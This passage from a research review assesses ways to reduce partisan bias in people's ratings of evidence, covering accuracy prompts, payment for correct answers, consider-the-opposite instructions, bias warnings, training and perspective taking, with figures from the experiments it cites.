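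People also show clear bias in experiments that ask everyone about accuracy. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled results from 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of news. People distinguished true news from false news well (*d* = 1.12), but they were considerably more sceptical of news that went against their politics (*d* = 0.78). Some of that difference may reflect reasonable prior beliefs, but asking about accuracy clearly did not eliminate it.

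In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five groups, including one that received an accuracy prompt and one that received nothing. Each person then rated how believable 20 claims were on a seven-point scale. The prompt widened the gap between the average ratings of true and false claims by 0.12 points (95 per cent interval −0.22 to 0.46).

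The paper's other figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so the estimate is a *d* of about 0.08 and the top of the interval is about 0.3. The experiment makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one. The comparison was exploratory, and participants judged short claims, not the quality of a study.

A longer briefing in the same experiment taught people which persuasion strategies are common in false claims and reminded them that persuasive language does not make a claim false. On average, it did not reliably improve discernment either, but for unfamiliar claims it widened the difference between ratings of true and false claims by 0.42 points, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.80. The accuracy prompt did almost nothing for those claims. This pattern fits Kunda's argument that the wish to be accurate helps only people who have a better way of reasoning available.

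Guo and colleagues also gave the prompt to two language models simulating survey respondents. The prompt had no effect on GPT-4o-mini and slightly improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's discernment. Both models are now well behind the best ones, so the result is a poor guide to how a current model would respond.

In a much larger experiment, the megastudy *Combating misinformation*, Fazio and colleagues compared nine interventions in an identical setting with 33,233 Americans. A wide variety of them improved discernment, both when people judged accuracy and when they decided what to share. This does not establish that a reminder alone improves judgements of accuracy, because research in this field also covers literacy tips, debunking and training in spotting manipulation techniques, all of which give people information or a method.

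### Better discernment or more doubt

An intervention may widen the difference between people's ratings of true and false claims without making them better at telling the two apart. Suppose a person accepts 95 per cent of true claims and 70 per cent of false ones, a difference of 25 points. After a warning about misinformation, the same person accepts 71 per cent of true claims and 29 per cent of false ones. The difference is now 42 points, which looks like a large improvement.

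Signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions made under uncertainty, separates discernment from strictness. It uses two quantities:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $H$ is the share of true items the person accepts, $F$ is the share of false items they accept, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. $d'$ measures discernment, and $c$ measures strictness. In the invented example, $d'$ is about 1.1 before and after the warning, while $c$ rises from about −1.1 to 0, so the person has become stricter but no better at telling true items from false ones.

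Most evaluations of remedies for misinformation have reported only simple differences. In *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) presented early work on a meta-analysis that applies signal detection theory to the raw data from many experiments. They concluded that it was not yet clear whether the remedies help people tell true information from false or just make them more sceptical.

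The evidence on other remedies is mixed. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 33 experiments on inoculation, which teaches people to recognise manipulative content, and found consistent gains in discrimination. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) studied fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in three countries. People became less likely to hold false beliefs but also more sceptical in general.

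Accuracy prompts seem fairly safe in this respect. In Pennycook and Rand's pooled data, they did not reduce willingness to share true headlines, and in the experiment by Guo and colleagues, belief in true claims was nearly identical in all five groups. *Good news or bad news?* (2025) describes one exception, a prompt that told high school students that positive content was more likely to be misinformation. It significantly reduced their intention to share false items but also slightly reduced their willingness to share true ones. A rating form that singled out one kind of study as suspect could have a similar side effect.

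Better discernment would not necessarily narrow the congeniality gap either. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (2025) distinguishes between people's sensitivity to truth, their general threshold for accepting claims, and their myside bias, the tendency to accept claims that suit their own side. People who scored higher on analytic reasoning were more sensitive to truth, but the researchers found no link between those scores and myside bias. Raters could therefore become better at spotting weak studies overall while still favouring studies whose conclusions they liked.

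### Paying people for correct answers

Paying people for correct answers gives them a reason to be accurate that competes with the wish to reach a particular conclusion. In 2015, Bullock and colleagues tested this with factual questions about politics, and Prior and colleagues tested it with questions about the economy. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) note in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* that payment has consistently reduced partisan disagreement in such experiments, but by widely varying amounts.

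In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) reported four preregistered experiments with 3,364 Americans. Participants judged the accuracy of 16 political headlines. Eight appealed more to Democrats and eight to Republicans, and half of each set were true. Some participants could earn a dollar for 15 correct answers or 50 cents for 13, scored against fact-checkers' verdicts. The researchers measured partisan bias as the number of congenial headlines a person accepted minus the number of uncongenial ones. Since the two sets contained equal numbers of true headlines, this measure is close to a congeniality gap.

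In the first experiment, payment reduced the gap from 1.91 headlines to 1.31 (*d* = 0.28), but raised the number of correct answers only from 10.4 to 11.0 out of 16. Nearly all of the change came from true headlines that suited the other party, of which unpaid participants accepted 38 per cent and paid participants 52 per cent. In the pooled data from all four experiments, payment increased acceptance of true headlines, more so when they suited the other party (*d* = 0.47) than when they suited the participant's own (*d* = 0.17). It had no reliable effect on acceptance of false headlines of either kind.

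Stein and colleagues used less familiar material: 20 findings from academic journals that were likely to please either liberals or conservatives. They summarised each finding at the length of a tweet and reversed half of them. In their first study, participants gained 10 cents for each message they correctly classified as true or false and lost 10 cents for each mistake. In the second, the stakes were $1.50 per message. Each gap in the table is the percentage of congenial items that participants accepted as true minus the percentage of uncongenial ones, and the reductions come from the unrounded figures.

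| Experiment | Stakes | Gap without payment | Gap with payment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues, first | Up to $1 in total | 24 | 16 | 31% |
| Rathje and colleagues, second | Up to $1 in total | 22 | 16 | 27% |
| Stein and colleagues, first | 10 cents per message | 27 | 18 | 34% |
| Stein and colleagues, second | $1.50 per message | 31 | 24 | 22% |

Larger payments do not seem to reduce the gap more than smaller ones do. The stakes were 15 times higher in one of the two studies by Stein and colleagues than in the other, and the gap still remained, though the comparison is rough because the studies recruited people from different platforms.

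Rathje and colleagues also found that a competing goal can weaken the effect of paying for accuracy. In their second experiment, some people could earn money for predicting which headlines members of their own party would like, and then earn more for judging which headlines were accurate. They told true headlines from false ones significantly less well than people paid only for accuracy, and not reliably better than people who received no bonus. If people filling in a rating form have to predict how colleagues or the public would react to a study before they rate its quality, their ratings might suffer in a similar way.

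Rathje and colleagues' fourth experiment tested an unpaid alternative, which would be easier to put into rater instructions. Participants read that most people value accuracy and that sharing inaccurate content damages a person's reputation. The instructions also told them to be as accurate as possible and promised feedback on their accuracy at the end. Participants given these instructions accepted 44 per cent of uncongenial true headlines, compared with 35 per cent in the control group and 49 per cent among people who were paid. The unpaid version's effect on the overall partisan gap was a little under half that of payment and could have been due to chance. The instructions combined several elements, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

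### Whether payment changes beliefs or only answers

People who are paid to agree with fact-checkers may report what they expect the fact-checkers to say rather than what they believe themselves. A referee raised this objection to a study by Rathje and colleagues, and Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* reproduces the exchange. The study had asked participants whether they had answered against their real beliefs, and 5 per cent admitted that they had. The referee thought that others had probably done so without admitting it, and noted that Americans are much more willing to agree that evolution is true "according to scientists" than that it is true.

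Rathje and colleagues reply that the unpaid version had similar though smaller effects and gave people no financial reason to misreport their beliefs. This only partly answers the objection, because participants in the unpaid group expected feedback on their accuracy, which also gave them some reason to guess the official verdict. Paid participants did spend slightly longer on each headline (*d* = 0.16), which suggests that some of them put in more effort.

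Stein and colleagues tested whether partisans only pretend to believe claims that suit them. If so, they should stop once pretending costs them enough money. But in the second study, 78 per cent of the partisan gap remained, and participants lost an average of $7.20 in bonuses because of it. A third study let people avoid risk, because calling a message false always paid nothing, while calling it true could gain or lose them money. Even when a wrong "true" cost three times as much as a right one earned, people accepted congenial messages more often than uncongenial ones. If they had been unsure and had used ideology only to break ties, they should have chosen the safe answer, "false", more often.

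Most of the gap therefore seems to reflect sincere beliefs. Stein and colleagues consider the remaining gap a lower bound on the real difference in beliefs, since some participants may have guessed what social scientists would say. The reduction under payment could come from people dropping a pretence, guessing the answer key, looking up answers or thinking more carefully, and these experiments cannot separate those possibilities.

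For an organisation that collects ratings, it might not matter much whether payment changes private beliefs, because a less partisan answer is useful even if the rater doesn't believe it. The need for an answer key is a bigger obstacle. Fact-checkers can usually settle whether a headline is true, but there is seldom an agreed answer to how strongly a particular study supports a claim. Where a key exists, payment rewards raters for matching it even when it is wrong. Stein and colleagues, for example, classed as true a message reporting a decline in undocumented migrants, which had been correct some years earlier but no longer matched the recent trend.

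### An accuracy instruction that asked for reasons

Researchers can also encourage accuracy without an answer key. In *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook (2014) asked Americans whether they supported an energy law and varied which parties' politicians appeared to endorse it. They also explicitly instructed some participants to form an accurate opinion, and these participants were less inclined to follow their party's endorsement.

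Besides mentioning accuracy, the instruction led participants to expect that they would have to justify their answers. Bolsen and colleagues chose this approach partly because Taber and Lodge had asked people to be even-handed so that they could explain the issue to other students, and still found clear bias. Bolsen and colleagues suspect that people preparing to explain an issue may collect facts to pass on without considering other viewpoints or defending their own opinion.

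The experiment provides only indirect evidence about ratings, because it measured support for a law rather than judgements of a study's quality. The instruction also combined a call for accuracy with the prospect of having to give reasons, so it is unclear which of the two weakened the influence of party.

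## Asking raters to consider the opposite, or warning them about bias

Under a consider-the-opposite instruction, raters ask themselves whether they would judge a study the same way had it pointed to the other conclusion, or they list reasons why they might be wrong. This gives them something more specific to do than a reminder to be accurate does. Two experiments published in 1984 made the technique well known, but a registered report from 2023 found no significant reduction in biased assimilation. The technique has a better record against anchoring, in which a number people have just seen influences their judgment, but anchoring occurs even when people have no stake in the answer. Warnings about bias and training courses have also had some success, mostly on outcomes other than ratings of evidence.

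### The experiments of 1984

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) started from Francis Bacon's observation that people fail to consider possibilities at odds with their current beliefs. If this failure causes the bias, asking people to be fair should do little, because they may sincerely think they already are. They would need a prompt to think of the possibility they have overlooked.

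One of the two experiments concerned biased assimilation of new evidence on social issues, which Lord and Lepper had studied with Ross in 1979. Axt and To (2024) write in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* that the prompt asked people to consider whether they would have judged a study's quality the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion. A supporter of the death penalty who reads a study finding that it does not deter murder would have to imagine a study with the same states, years and gaps in the data, but a result in favour of deterrence. If the gaps would then have seemed minor, the supporter is applying a double standard.

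The other experiment concerned how people test their impressions of someone's personality. Someone checking whether a new acquaintance is an extravert, for example, may ask about parties but never about evenings spent alone. Most people don't care much whether a stranger is an extravert, so a benefit in this task shows that the technique can improve reasoning, but not that it can overcome the wish for a particular conclusion.

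In two experiments, researchers prompted people to consider the opposite, either through explicit instructions or through materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. They compared these prompts with an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected bias more than the instruction to be fair did.

This comparison helps to answer the objection that participants guess what the researchers hope to find and supply it. A request to be unbiased makes that hope more obvious, so if participants were only trying to please, it should have worked at least as well. The argument is not conclusive, because someone asked whether they would have given the same rating can also guess that the approved answer is yes. The comparison is still useful for anyone writing rater instructions, since most already include a request to be objective,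 and Taber and Lodge's participants remained biased after a similar one.

The size of the benefit is much less certain than its direction. Lord and colleagues had about 150 participants across two experiments. If they were split evenly into two groups per experiment, each group had about 37 people, and a difference would need a *d* of about 0.46 to be statistically significant. With three groups per experiment, it would need about 0.57. A true effect smaller than the threshold reaches significance only when chance enlarges it, so small experiments with significant results tend to overstate a technique's effect.

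### How the question might change a rating

The question might lead raters to notice a double standard and correct it. Axt and To list other explanations for the technique's successes. Thinking about the opposite may make people less certain, so that they move their ratings towards the middle of the scale. Or they may split the difference between their first judgement and the opposing one. Each of these responses would narrow the congeniality gap, but with a different side effect.

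Suppose that a rater scores studies from 1 to 7, where 4 is the midpoint. Uncertainty and splitting the difference both pull the first rating $r$ some fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards another value $t$:

$$r' = (1-\lambda)\,r + \lambda t$$

$t$ is the midpoint for an uncertain rater, and whatever rating the opposing case suggests for a rater who splits the difference. If raters use a form to list reasons why a study might be wrong, that rating may be close to 1. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the uncertain rater moves halfway to 4, and the rater who splits the difference moves a quarter of the way to 1.

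| | No prompt | Corrects a double standard | Becomes uncertain | Splits the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong congenial study | 6 | 5.5 | 5 | 4.75 |
| Strong uncongenial study | 5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Weak congenial study | 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 3.25 |
| Weak uncongenial study | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Congeniality gap | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Strong minus weak | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Average rating | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.25 | 3.63 |

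Only the rater who corrects a double standard becomes fairer without getting worse at telling strong studies from weak ones. The uncertain rater's gap falls by half, but so does the difference between strong and weak studies, and all four studies stay in the same order. An organisation that looked only at the gap would conclude that the prompt had halved the bias, when it had only moved the ratings closer together. Dividing the gap by the spread of the ratings would show this, because the spread also halves and the ratio stays the same.

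Splitting the difference also has the side effect of shifting ratings generally in whichever direction the question points. Asking only for a study's possible faults would make raters harsher on everything, including studies they had judged correctly. The 1984 question avoids this because it asks about the opposite result, which encourages raters to be more generous to studies that contradict their views.

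Raters who notice their own double standard may overcorrect for it, because they have to guess how large it is. *Reactance to Transgressors* describes earlier research in which people who tried to correct for a bias often went too far. A rater who overcorrected would favour uncongenial studies over congenial ones, and the gap would become negative.

People may also judge how likely an alternative is by how easily they can imagine it. If so, asking for too many reasons in its favor should backfire, because someone who struggles to find a tenth reason may conclude that their first view was right. Consistent with this, a 2002 experiment by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found that listing two reasons reduced hindsight bias (the feeling of having known the outcome all along), but listing ten did not.

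A related technique is to consider any plausible alternative. In research on it, people read information showing no link between a taste for risk and success as a firefighter, then explained why a link might exist. Those who also explained a second possibility, such as no link at all, judged the information more accurately. According to Axt and To, a follow-up suggested that the technique works only if people find the alternative believable. That could be a problem with committed raters, who may be able to describe the opposing view but find it absurd. The 1984 question may suit them better because it only asks them to imagine a different result, not to believe it.

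### The registered report of 2023

Lilienfeld, Ammirati and Landfield argued in *Giving Debiasing Away* (2009) that psychologists had put far more effort into cataloguing biases than reducing them. They thought confirmation bias was especially harmful because it contributes to ideological extremism. This bias is the tendency to seek out evidence for one's views and to dismiss or reinterpret evidence against them. They described consider-the-opposite techniques as at least somewhat effective, but found the evidence on remedies for confirmation bias scarce and mixed. They borrowed the phrase "ideological immune system" for people's defences against evidence that contradicts entrenched views.

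The phrase reappears in the title of the most direct later test, *Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023). The researchers compared a control group with groups that received a consider-the-opposite technique, teaching about bias, or a social norm. Norm-based remedies work through people's sense of what others do or approve of.

The study measured two kinds of confirmation bias, biased assimilation and selective exposure (choosing to read material that agrees with one's views). The control group showed both, so this experiment had a clear bias to remove, unlike Zhao's on self-affirmation.

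None of the three remedies significantly reduced biased assimilation compared with the control group. The social norm reduced selective exposure, but the researchers found little evidence that considering the opposite or teaching about bias did.

Even a fairly large experiment can miss a small benefit, because a comparison of two groups needs about 390 people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a *d* of 0.2. A non-significant result therefore does not establish that a remedy has no effect, but it is evidence against the idea that one of these techniques can reliably remove most of the bias.

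The social norm's success with selective exposure has limited relevance to rating forms, because raters usually grade the sources they receive. Selective exposure matters mainly when they search for further evidence themselves. The finding also needs replication, because the three remedies and two outcomes produced six comparisons with the control group. If no remedy worked and the researchers tested each comparison at the usual 5 per cent level, at least one would appear to succeed by chance about a quarter of the time. Rathje and colleagues' unpaid accuracy message, which also appealed to a norm, had no reliable effect on the partisan gap.

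### Why the results might conflict

The main finding in 1984 was that considering the opposite worked better than a request to be fair, whereas the 2023 result came from a comparison with a control group. Both could be right if asking people to be fair makes them more biased than saying nothing, perhaps because they feel more entitled to their verdict once they have promised to be objective. But neither study provides evidence of such an effect, and even if it exists, an instruction that only works better than a harmful one would be a poor remedy.

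Supervision is another possible difference. Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues point out in *Designing to Debias* (2020) that a researcher was present in most of the earlier consider-the-opposite experiments. People may take a question more seriously when someone is watching, and they can skip a question that they answer only in their head. But the technique can still work without a researcher present, because Nagtegaal and colleagues obtained clear effects from an online survey that required people to write down their reasons before continuing.

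Considering the opposite may also be attractive because it has worked against other biases. Axt and To call it widely successful and cite reductions in hindsight bias, overconfidence and anchoring, but only one of their examples concerns how people evaluate a study that agrees or disagrees with their beliefs. That example has the same design and prompt as the 1984 experiment.

The simplest explanation is that the true effect on biased assimilation is smaller than the early experiments suggested, and possibly close to zero. Small samples exaggerate the effects that reach publication, and the larger replications of self-affirmation and accuracy prompts also produced weaker results than the originals. The 2023 study should carry more weight because it was a registered report. The question may still be worth asking, since it takes seconds and neither study found evidence that it increases bias.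 But an organisation can't assume that adding it to a rating form solves the problem.

### Better results against anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to estimate an unknown quantity by starting from a number that happens to be available. It can affect raters when a form shows an earlier score, even if they have no wish for the score to be right. The usual explanation is that seeing the number makes people think of information that fits it. Thinking of reasons against the number should therefore bring other information to mind.

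Nagtegaal and colleagues tested this on 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom. In one task, participants set the maximum number of days for replying to a citizen's email, and in another they rated an employee's performance from 0 to 100. Each scenario contained either a low or a high number. Some participants also had to give two reasons why the low number was too low or the high number was too high. The researchers asked for two reasons partly because people in informal trials found it difficult to give a third.

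Wong (2024), in *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, later used the same method for companies' ratings of their suppliers. The analysis included 406 people in six groups, with an average of more than six years' experience of evaluating suppliers. They saw that a supplier had scored either 2 or 8 out of 9 for cost in the previous year, and then rated its current performance. Before rating it, some gave two reasons why the old score was too low or too high. The table gives the average judgements in both studies. The *d* for the low supplier score was calculated from the published test statistic.

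| Judgement and earlier number | No prompt | Two reasons against the number | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to reply, low number | 3.69 | 5.20 | 0.43 |
| Days to reply, high number | 23.73 | 19.00 | 0.26 |
| Employee rating, low number | 69.69 | 71.73 | 0.23 |
| Employee rating, high number | 88.24 | 81.56 | 0.76 |
| Supplier's cost rating, low score | 4.58 | 4.76 | 0.13 |
| Supplier's cost rating, high score | 6.21 | 5.75 | 0.33 |

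In the British survey, the prompt reduced the difference between the low-number and high-number groups by 31 per cent for email replies and 47 per cent for employee ratings. All four changes were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. More than half of the difference remained on both measures. The effect seemed to vary between managers and other employees, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

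The supplier results are weaker. The prompt reduced the difference in cost ratings by 39 per cent, but the overall tests found no significant effect of the remedies on ratings of cost, quality, service or delivery. After a high score, ratings for cost and quality fell by 0.46 points each, but both changes are significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction. After a low score, none of the four ratings changed reliably. Wong also asked some participants to imagine the best and worst possible suppliers before they saw the old score. This raised ratings after a low score but did not lower them after a high one.

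These experiments show that a written consider-the-opposite task can change ratings, but it is hard to say how much of the change reflects better thinking. The form told participants that the number was too high or too low, so someone who accepted this and adjusted their answer without further thought would produce the same pattern. An organisation can rarely give raters such a hint about a study, because it does not know in advance which ratings are too high. Nagtegaal and colleagues add that writing down reasons might make people feel accountable, which could also affect their ratings.

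Participants in these tasks did not have to give up beliefs they cared about. The researchers supplied the anchors, and public employees probably have no strong attachment to a 20-day limit on answering emails. A rater who dislikes a study's conclusion may have both a reason to resist the prompt and ready arguments for doing so. The results therefore support using the prompt more narrowly, when raters can see an earlier score. Asking them for two reasons why that score might be wrong could weaken its influence.

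Police investigators can become attached to a theory about a suspect, an attachment somewhere between anchoring and political conviction. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, researchers led people to suspect a particular man and told some of them to look for evidence that would prove their theory wrong. The instructions changed the investigative steps people proposed. The researchers acknowledge that participants might just have repeated the instruction, but they doubt it, because people told to focus on the evidence also proposed more attempts to disprove the theory, without being asked to. The study measured people's plans for gathering evidence rather than their ratings of evidence already gathered.

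Another form of the technique asks people to argue against a belief after the evidence for it has been discredited. In *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, researchers told participants that a study they had read was invented and that the opposite hypothesis might be true. The participants then wrote at least three arguments for that hypothesis, with one example to help them. This is a useful model for writing such a task, but it aims to undo the lingering influence of a false study, whereas a rater has to judge a real study whose value is still in question.

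### Warnings about bias

A warning tells people that something irrelevant may be affecting their judgement and leaves them to correct for it. To do so, they must accept that the warning applies to them, want to correct the bias, and know how much to correct. The first condition is hard to meet because of the bias blind spot. People readily see confirmation bias in others but not in themselves, as Lilienfeld and colleagues explain, so they can agree with a warning but think it applies only to their opponents.

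The second condition can also fail. In *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (2023), Cusimano and Lombrozo argue that people sometimes know that their moral commitments have influenced a belief and approve of it. Such a person would learn nothing new from a warning. This may be true of a rater who thinks it would be wrong to give any credit to a study with a harmful conclusion, whereas a rater who has failed to notice a double standard could learn of it from a warning.

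Ferrari (2026), in the registered report *Does Informing Partisans About Partisan Bias Reduce Partisan Bias?*, tested a warning about partisan bias. The survey included 798 American adults, and the analysis left out people who supported neither party. Participants said whether they supported or opposed eight policies. Four were prominent, such as the minimum wage and background checks for gun owners, and four were obscure, such as electronic filing for government agencies. For each policy, participants were randomly assigned to read that Republicans in Congress supported it and Democrats opposed it, to read the reverse, or to read nothing about the parties' positions.

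All participants were asked to think carefully about the policies. Half of the conditions added a warning that members of Congress from the participant's own party sometimes support policies that many of the party's voters would reject if they thought carefully, followed by a matching sentence about the other party. This wording partly avoids the blind spot because it criticises politicians' positions as a poor guide rather than accusing the reader of bias.

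Ferrari measured how much the warning changed the effect of party endorsements. If $S$ is the share of a party's voters who support a policy, the quantity is

$$\tau = (S_{\text{warned, cue}} - S_{\text{warned, no cue}}) - (S_{\text{unwarned, cue}} - S_{\text{unwarned, no cue}})$$

where "cue" means that participants learned the parties' positions. The subtraction removes any general effect of the warning on support for policies. If party endorsements influence warned and unwarned voters equally, $\tau$ is zero.

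When Republicans in Congress supported the policies, the warning reduced the influence of that information by 13.8 percentage points among Republican voters. The reduction among Democratic voters was 6 points and only marginally significant. When Democrats in Congress supported the policies, the warning had no significant effect on either group. One clear result out of four is weak evidence that warnings work in general, especially since there is no obvious reason why a warning would work for one party's positions and not the other's. The warning did make partisans less confident that they could infer a policy's content from its supporters.

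Ferrari distinguishes two reasons why voters follow a party. They may use its endorsement to judge a policy they know little about, or they may support the policy out of loyalty. A warning that endorsements are unreliable gives voters a reason to stop using them as a shortcut, but it gives loyal partisans no new reason to change sides. The experiment was not designed to separate these motives. It measured support for policies, some of which involved firm convictions, and no one rated any evidence. If the same distinction applies to raters, a warning on a rating form might work better against a shortcut, such as trusting any study from a respected institution, than against bias from wanting a particular conclusion.

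Warnings have worked better against simpler influences. In a 1998 experiment that Ferrari used as a model, Petty, Wegener and White told people that their liking for a speaker could affect their opinion of the message, and the effect then typically disappeared. Liking for a speaker is easier to set aside than a political identity, partly because few people would defend liking someone as a reason to believe their argument.

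### Training

Unlike a warning of a sentence or two, training gives people repeated practice, often with feedback. Lilienfeld and colleagues describe a long disagreement about whether teaching people about biases is enough. In 1981 the psychologist Hal Arkes called such teaching on its own "absolutely worthless", because people are usually unaware of what influences their judgements. Others had found that short tutorials reduced some errors. The 2023 registered report supports the sceptics on biased assimilation, which teaching about bias did not significantly reduce.

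More intensive training seems to work better. Axt and To describe an interactive course that first leads people into confirmation bias, then shows them how biased they were, and has experts explain the error on video. The course reduced confirmation bias in new tasks, and business students who had taken it did better on a later case study that often elicits the bias. Showing people their own mistakes may be important because it makes it harder for them to believe that only other people are biased.

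Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Training Reduces Confirmation Bias in National Risk Analysts*, extended this research to professionals who weigh evidence. Their result is encouraging for organisations with paid raters because it suggests that training can help even experienced analysts. But analysts are usually less attached to a working hypothesis than voters are to a political cause, so reducing confirmation bias in risk analysis does not guarantee a smaller congeniality gap on the death penalty.

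The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis of 54 randomised trials of educational programmes, with 10,941 participants. Its main estimate, based on 160 results from 41 of the trials, was that training reduced biased responses by a *g* of 0.26 (95 per cent interval 0.14 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person would do better than about 60 per cent of untrained people, compared with 50 per cent if training had no effect.

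Even this modest figure may be too high. The reviewers rated every trial as having an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods, and they saw some sign that unsuccessful trials had gone unpublished. The estimate also combines many different biases, some of which proved hard to reduce. Most of the programmes taught thinking strategies and did not necessarily challenge a conviction. The estimate is therefore a rough guide to how much training can improve reasoning in general, and it does not predict how much training would reduce the congeniality gap.

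People also tend to learn the task they practise and little else. van Brussel, Timmermans and colleagues (2020), in *‘Consider the Opposite’*, ran a preregistered study in which 132 university students took a test of confirmation bias. One group then received no training, while four groups watched a video that taught the consider-the-opposite strategy. Of those four, one only watched the video, one also practised without feedback, and two practised with feedback, which was either a worked example or just the correct answer. Students who received feedback did better on later confirmation-bias problems than students who did not, and the type of feedback made no difference.

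When the problems involved other biases, an exploratory analysis found no differences between the groups. Each group had only about 26 students, and the test they took beforehand was unreliable, so the study could have missed a small benefit. Still, the result fits older findings. Axt and To mention that weather forecasters, who are very accurate about the chance of rain, were more overconfident than university students on general knowledge questions.

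Feedback is important in training, but raters seldom find out how good a study really was, whereas a weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained. Trainers could address this by having raters score pairs of invented studies with the same methods and opposite results, mixed in with other material. Neither study would have a correct score, but trainers could show raters how differently they had scored the two. This would give raters feedback on the bias the training is meant to reduce, and it would involve beliefs they care about, unlike the problems in most training courses.

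## Asking raters to take another person's perspective

Perspective taking means imagining an issue or a piece of evidence as someone with another view would see it. Researchers use the term for several quite different instructions. People who imagine an opponent's life and feelings tend to become more sympathetic, but in one series of experiments they also became less open to the opponent's arguments than people who listed reasons for the other side. Nearly all of this research measured attitudes to policies or warmth towards people. No published experiment seems to have tested whether perspective taking narrows the congeniality gap in ratings of evidence.

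### Feelings, reasons and the neutral outsider

Suppose a rater who supports the death penalty has to grade a study that found no deterrent effect. An organisation could tell the rater to imagine how an opponent of the death penalty feels. It could instead ask for the best reasons an opponent would give for trusting the study. Or it could tell the rater to grade the study as a neutral outsider would.

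Some raters may distrust a study partly because they dislike the people who cite it. Imagining how those people feel might reduce this hostility and make raters less motivated to distrust the study. But their feelings have no bearing on the quality of the research, such as whether the researchers compared suitable states, so a sympathetic rater could rate a weak study too favorably.

Stating an opponent's reasons might bring in information the rater would otherwise miss, much as considering the opposite does. For example, an opponent might point out that neighbouring states have similar economies, which makes a comparison between them more convincing. The rater should still treat the opponent's view as a second opinion. A rater who adopted it completely would favour the studies the opponent likes, which would reverse the congeniality gap instead of closing it.

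Asking raters to judge evidence as an outsider would gives them no new information, but it requires them to apply the same standard to both sides. Its weakness is that raters have to imagine the outsider themselves. Kunda thought that people who want a particular conclusion already try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. If so, many raters would probably imagine an outsider who agrees with them.

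### Arguing as an opponent would

Earlier research had found that people become more open to a view they reject when they come up with arguments for it. Catapano, Tormala and Rucker (2019) found in *Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion* that this works less well when people argue from the perspective of someone who holds that view. Their three preregistered experiments had 2,734 participants in total.

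Kellogg Insight's *How (Not) to Change Someone's Mind* (2019) describes two of the experiments. In one, 484 Reddit users rated their support for universal health care from 0 to 100, then prepared to debate another user, described as a 22-year-old man from Ohio with the opposite political ideology. The opponent was fictitious and no debate took place. The control group thought of reasons why someone might take the other side. The perspective-taking group pictured their opponent's life, experiences and feelings, and gave reasons why he might hold his position.

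Attitudes moved by an average of 1.52 points in the control group and 0.39 in the perspective-taking group. The other experiment asked 1,200 people about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and did not mention a debate. Attitudes moved by 5.51 points among people who only generated arguments and by 1.72 among those who argued as someone with a different ideology. The Association for Psychological Science's *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open* notes that perspective taking might entrench people who see the other side as a competitor. Competition can't be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appeared without a debate.

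Perspective taking weakened the benefit of arguing against oneself, but the average attitude did not harden, so what researchers call a backfire effect is only relative to the control group. Catapano considers arguing for the other side without perspective taking "quite effective", according to the Association for Psychological Science, but that benefit is also uncertain because every control group generated arguments. Without a group that did nothing, some of the attitude change could come from answering the same question twice.

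### Why people find these arguments weak

Catapano and colleagues attribute the result to a clash of values. Someone who argues as an opponent gives reasons that appeal to the opponent's values, and then finds those reasons unconvincing. For example, a supporter of universal health care arguing as a conservative might write that the government should stay out of people's lives. If asked only for reasons against the policy, the same supporter might write that very sick patients might have to wait longer for treatment, a reason they would take seriously.

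In the health care experiment, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well their arguments fitted their own values. The average was 3.53 in the control group and 3.27 in the perspective-taking group, a small difference that gives the explanation only weak support. The basic income experiment gives it better support. A third group in that experiment argued as someone who shared their ideology but disagreed with them about basic income, and their attitudes changed much more than the control group's.

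The size of that change surprised the researchers. In Kellogg Insight, Rucker suggests that people dislike disagreement within their own ideological group and adjust their views to restore harmony. That would be a poor reason to change a rating, since a political ally's belief doesn't make the evidence stronger.

The values account also suggests that the backfire might be weaker when people evaluate studies, because judging whether a sample was too small depends much less on a person's values than judging whether the government should pay for health care. A rater who thinks an opponent's politics are absurd could still accept the opponent's point about a missing control group. This is only an inference from the values account, because participants in the experiments were asked for arguments about policies.

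### Conditions behind the positive results

The best-known positive result comes from Tuller and colleagues (2015), as summarised in *Reflective political reasoning* (Muradova and Arceneaux, 2021). Their four experiments tested whether writing from an opponent's perspective would move people towards the opponent's position. People did moderate their views, even on abortion, but the effect seemed to depend on both having met the opponent and feeling accountable to them.

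People learn about someone by meeting them, and accountability gives them a reason to describe that person's view fairly. A rating form normally provides neither. The debate in the health care experiment was a weak substitute for meeting someone, since participants had read only a brief description of their opponent. Accountability may also work without any perspective taking, so Tuller and colleagues' results do not show how much the writing alone would achieve.

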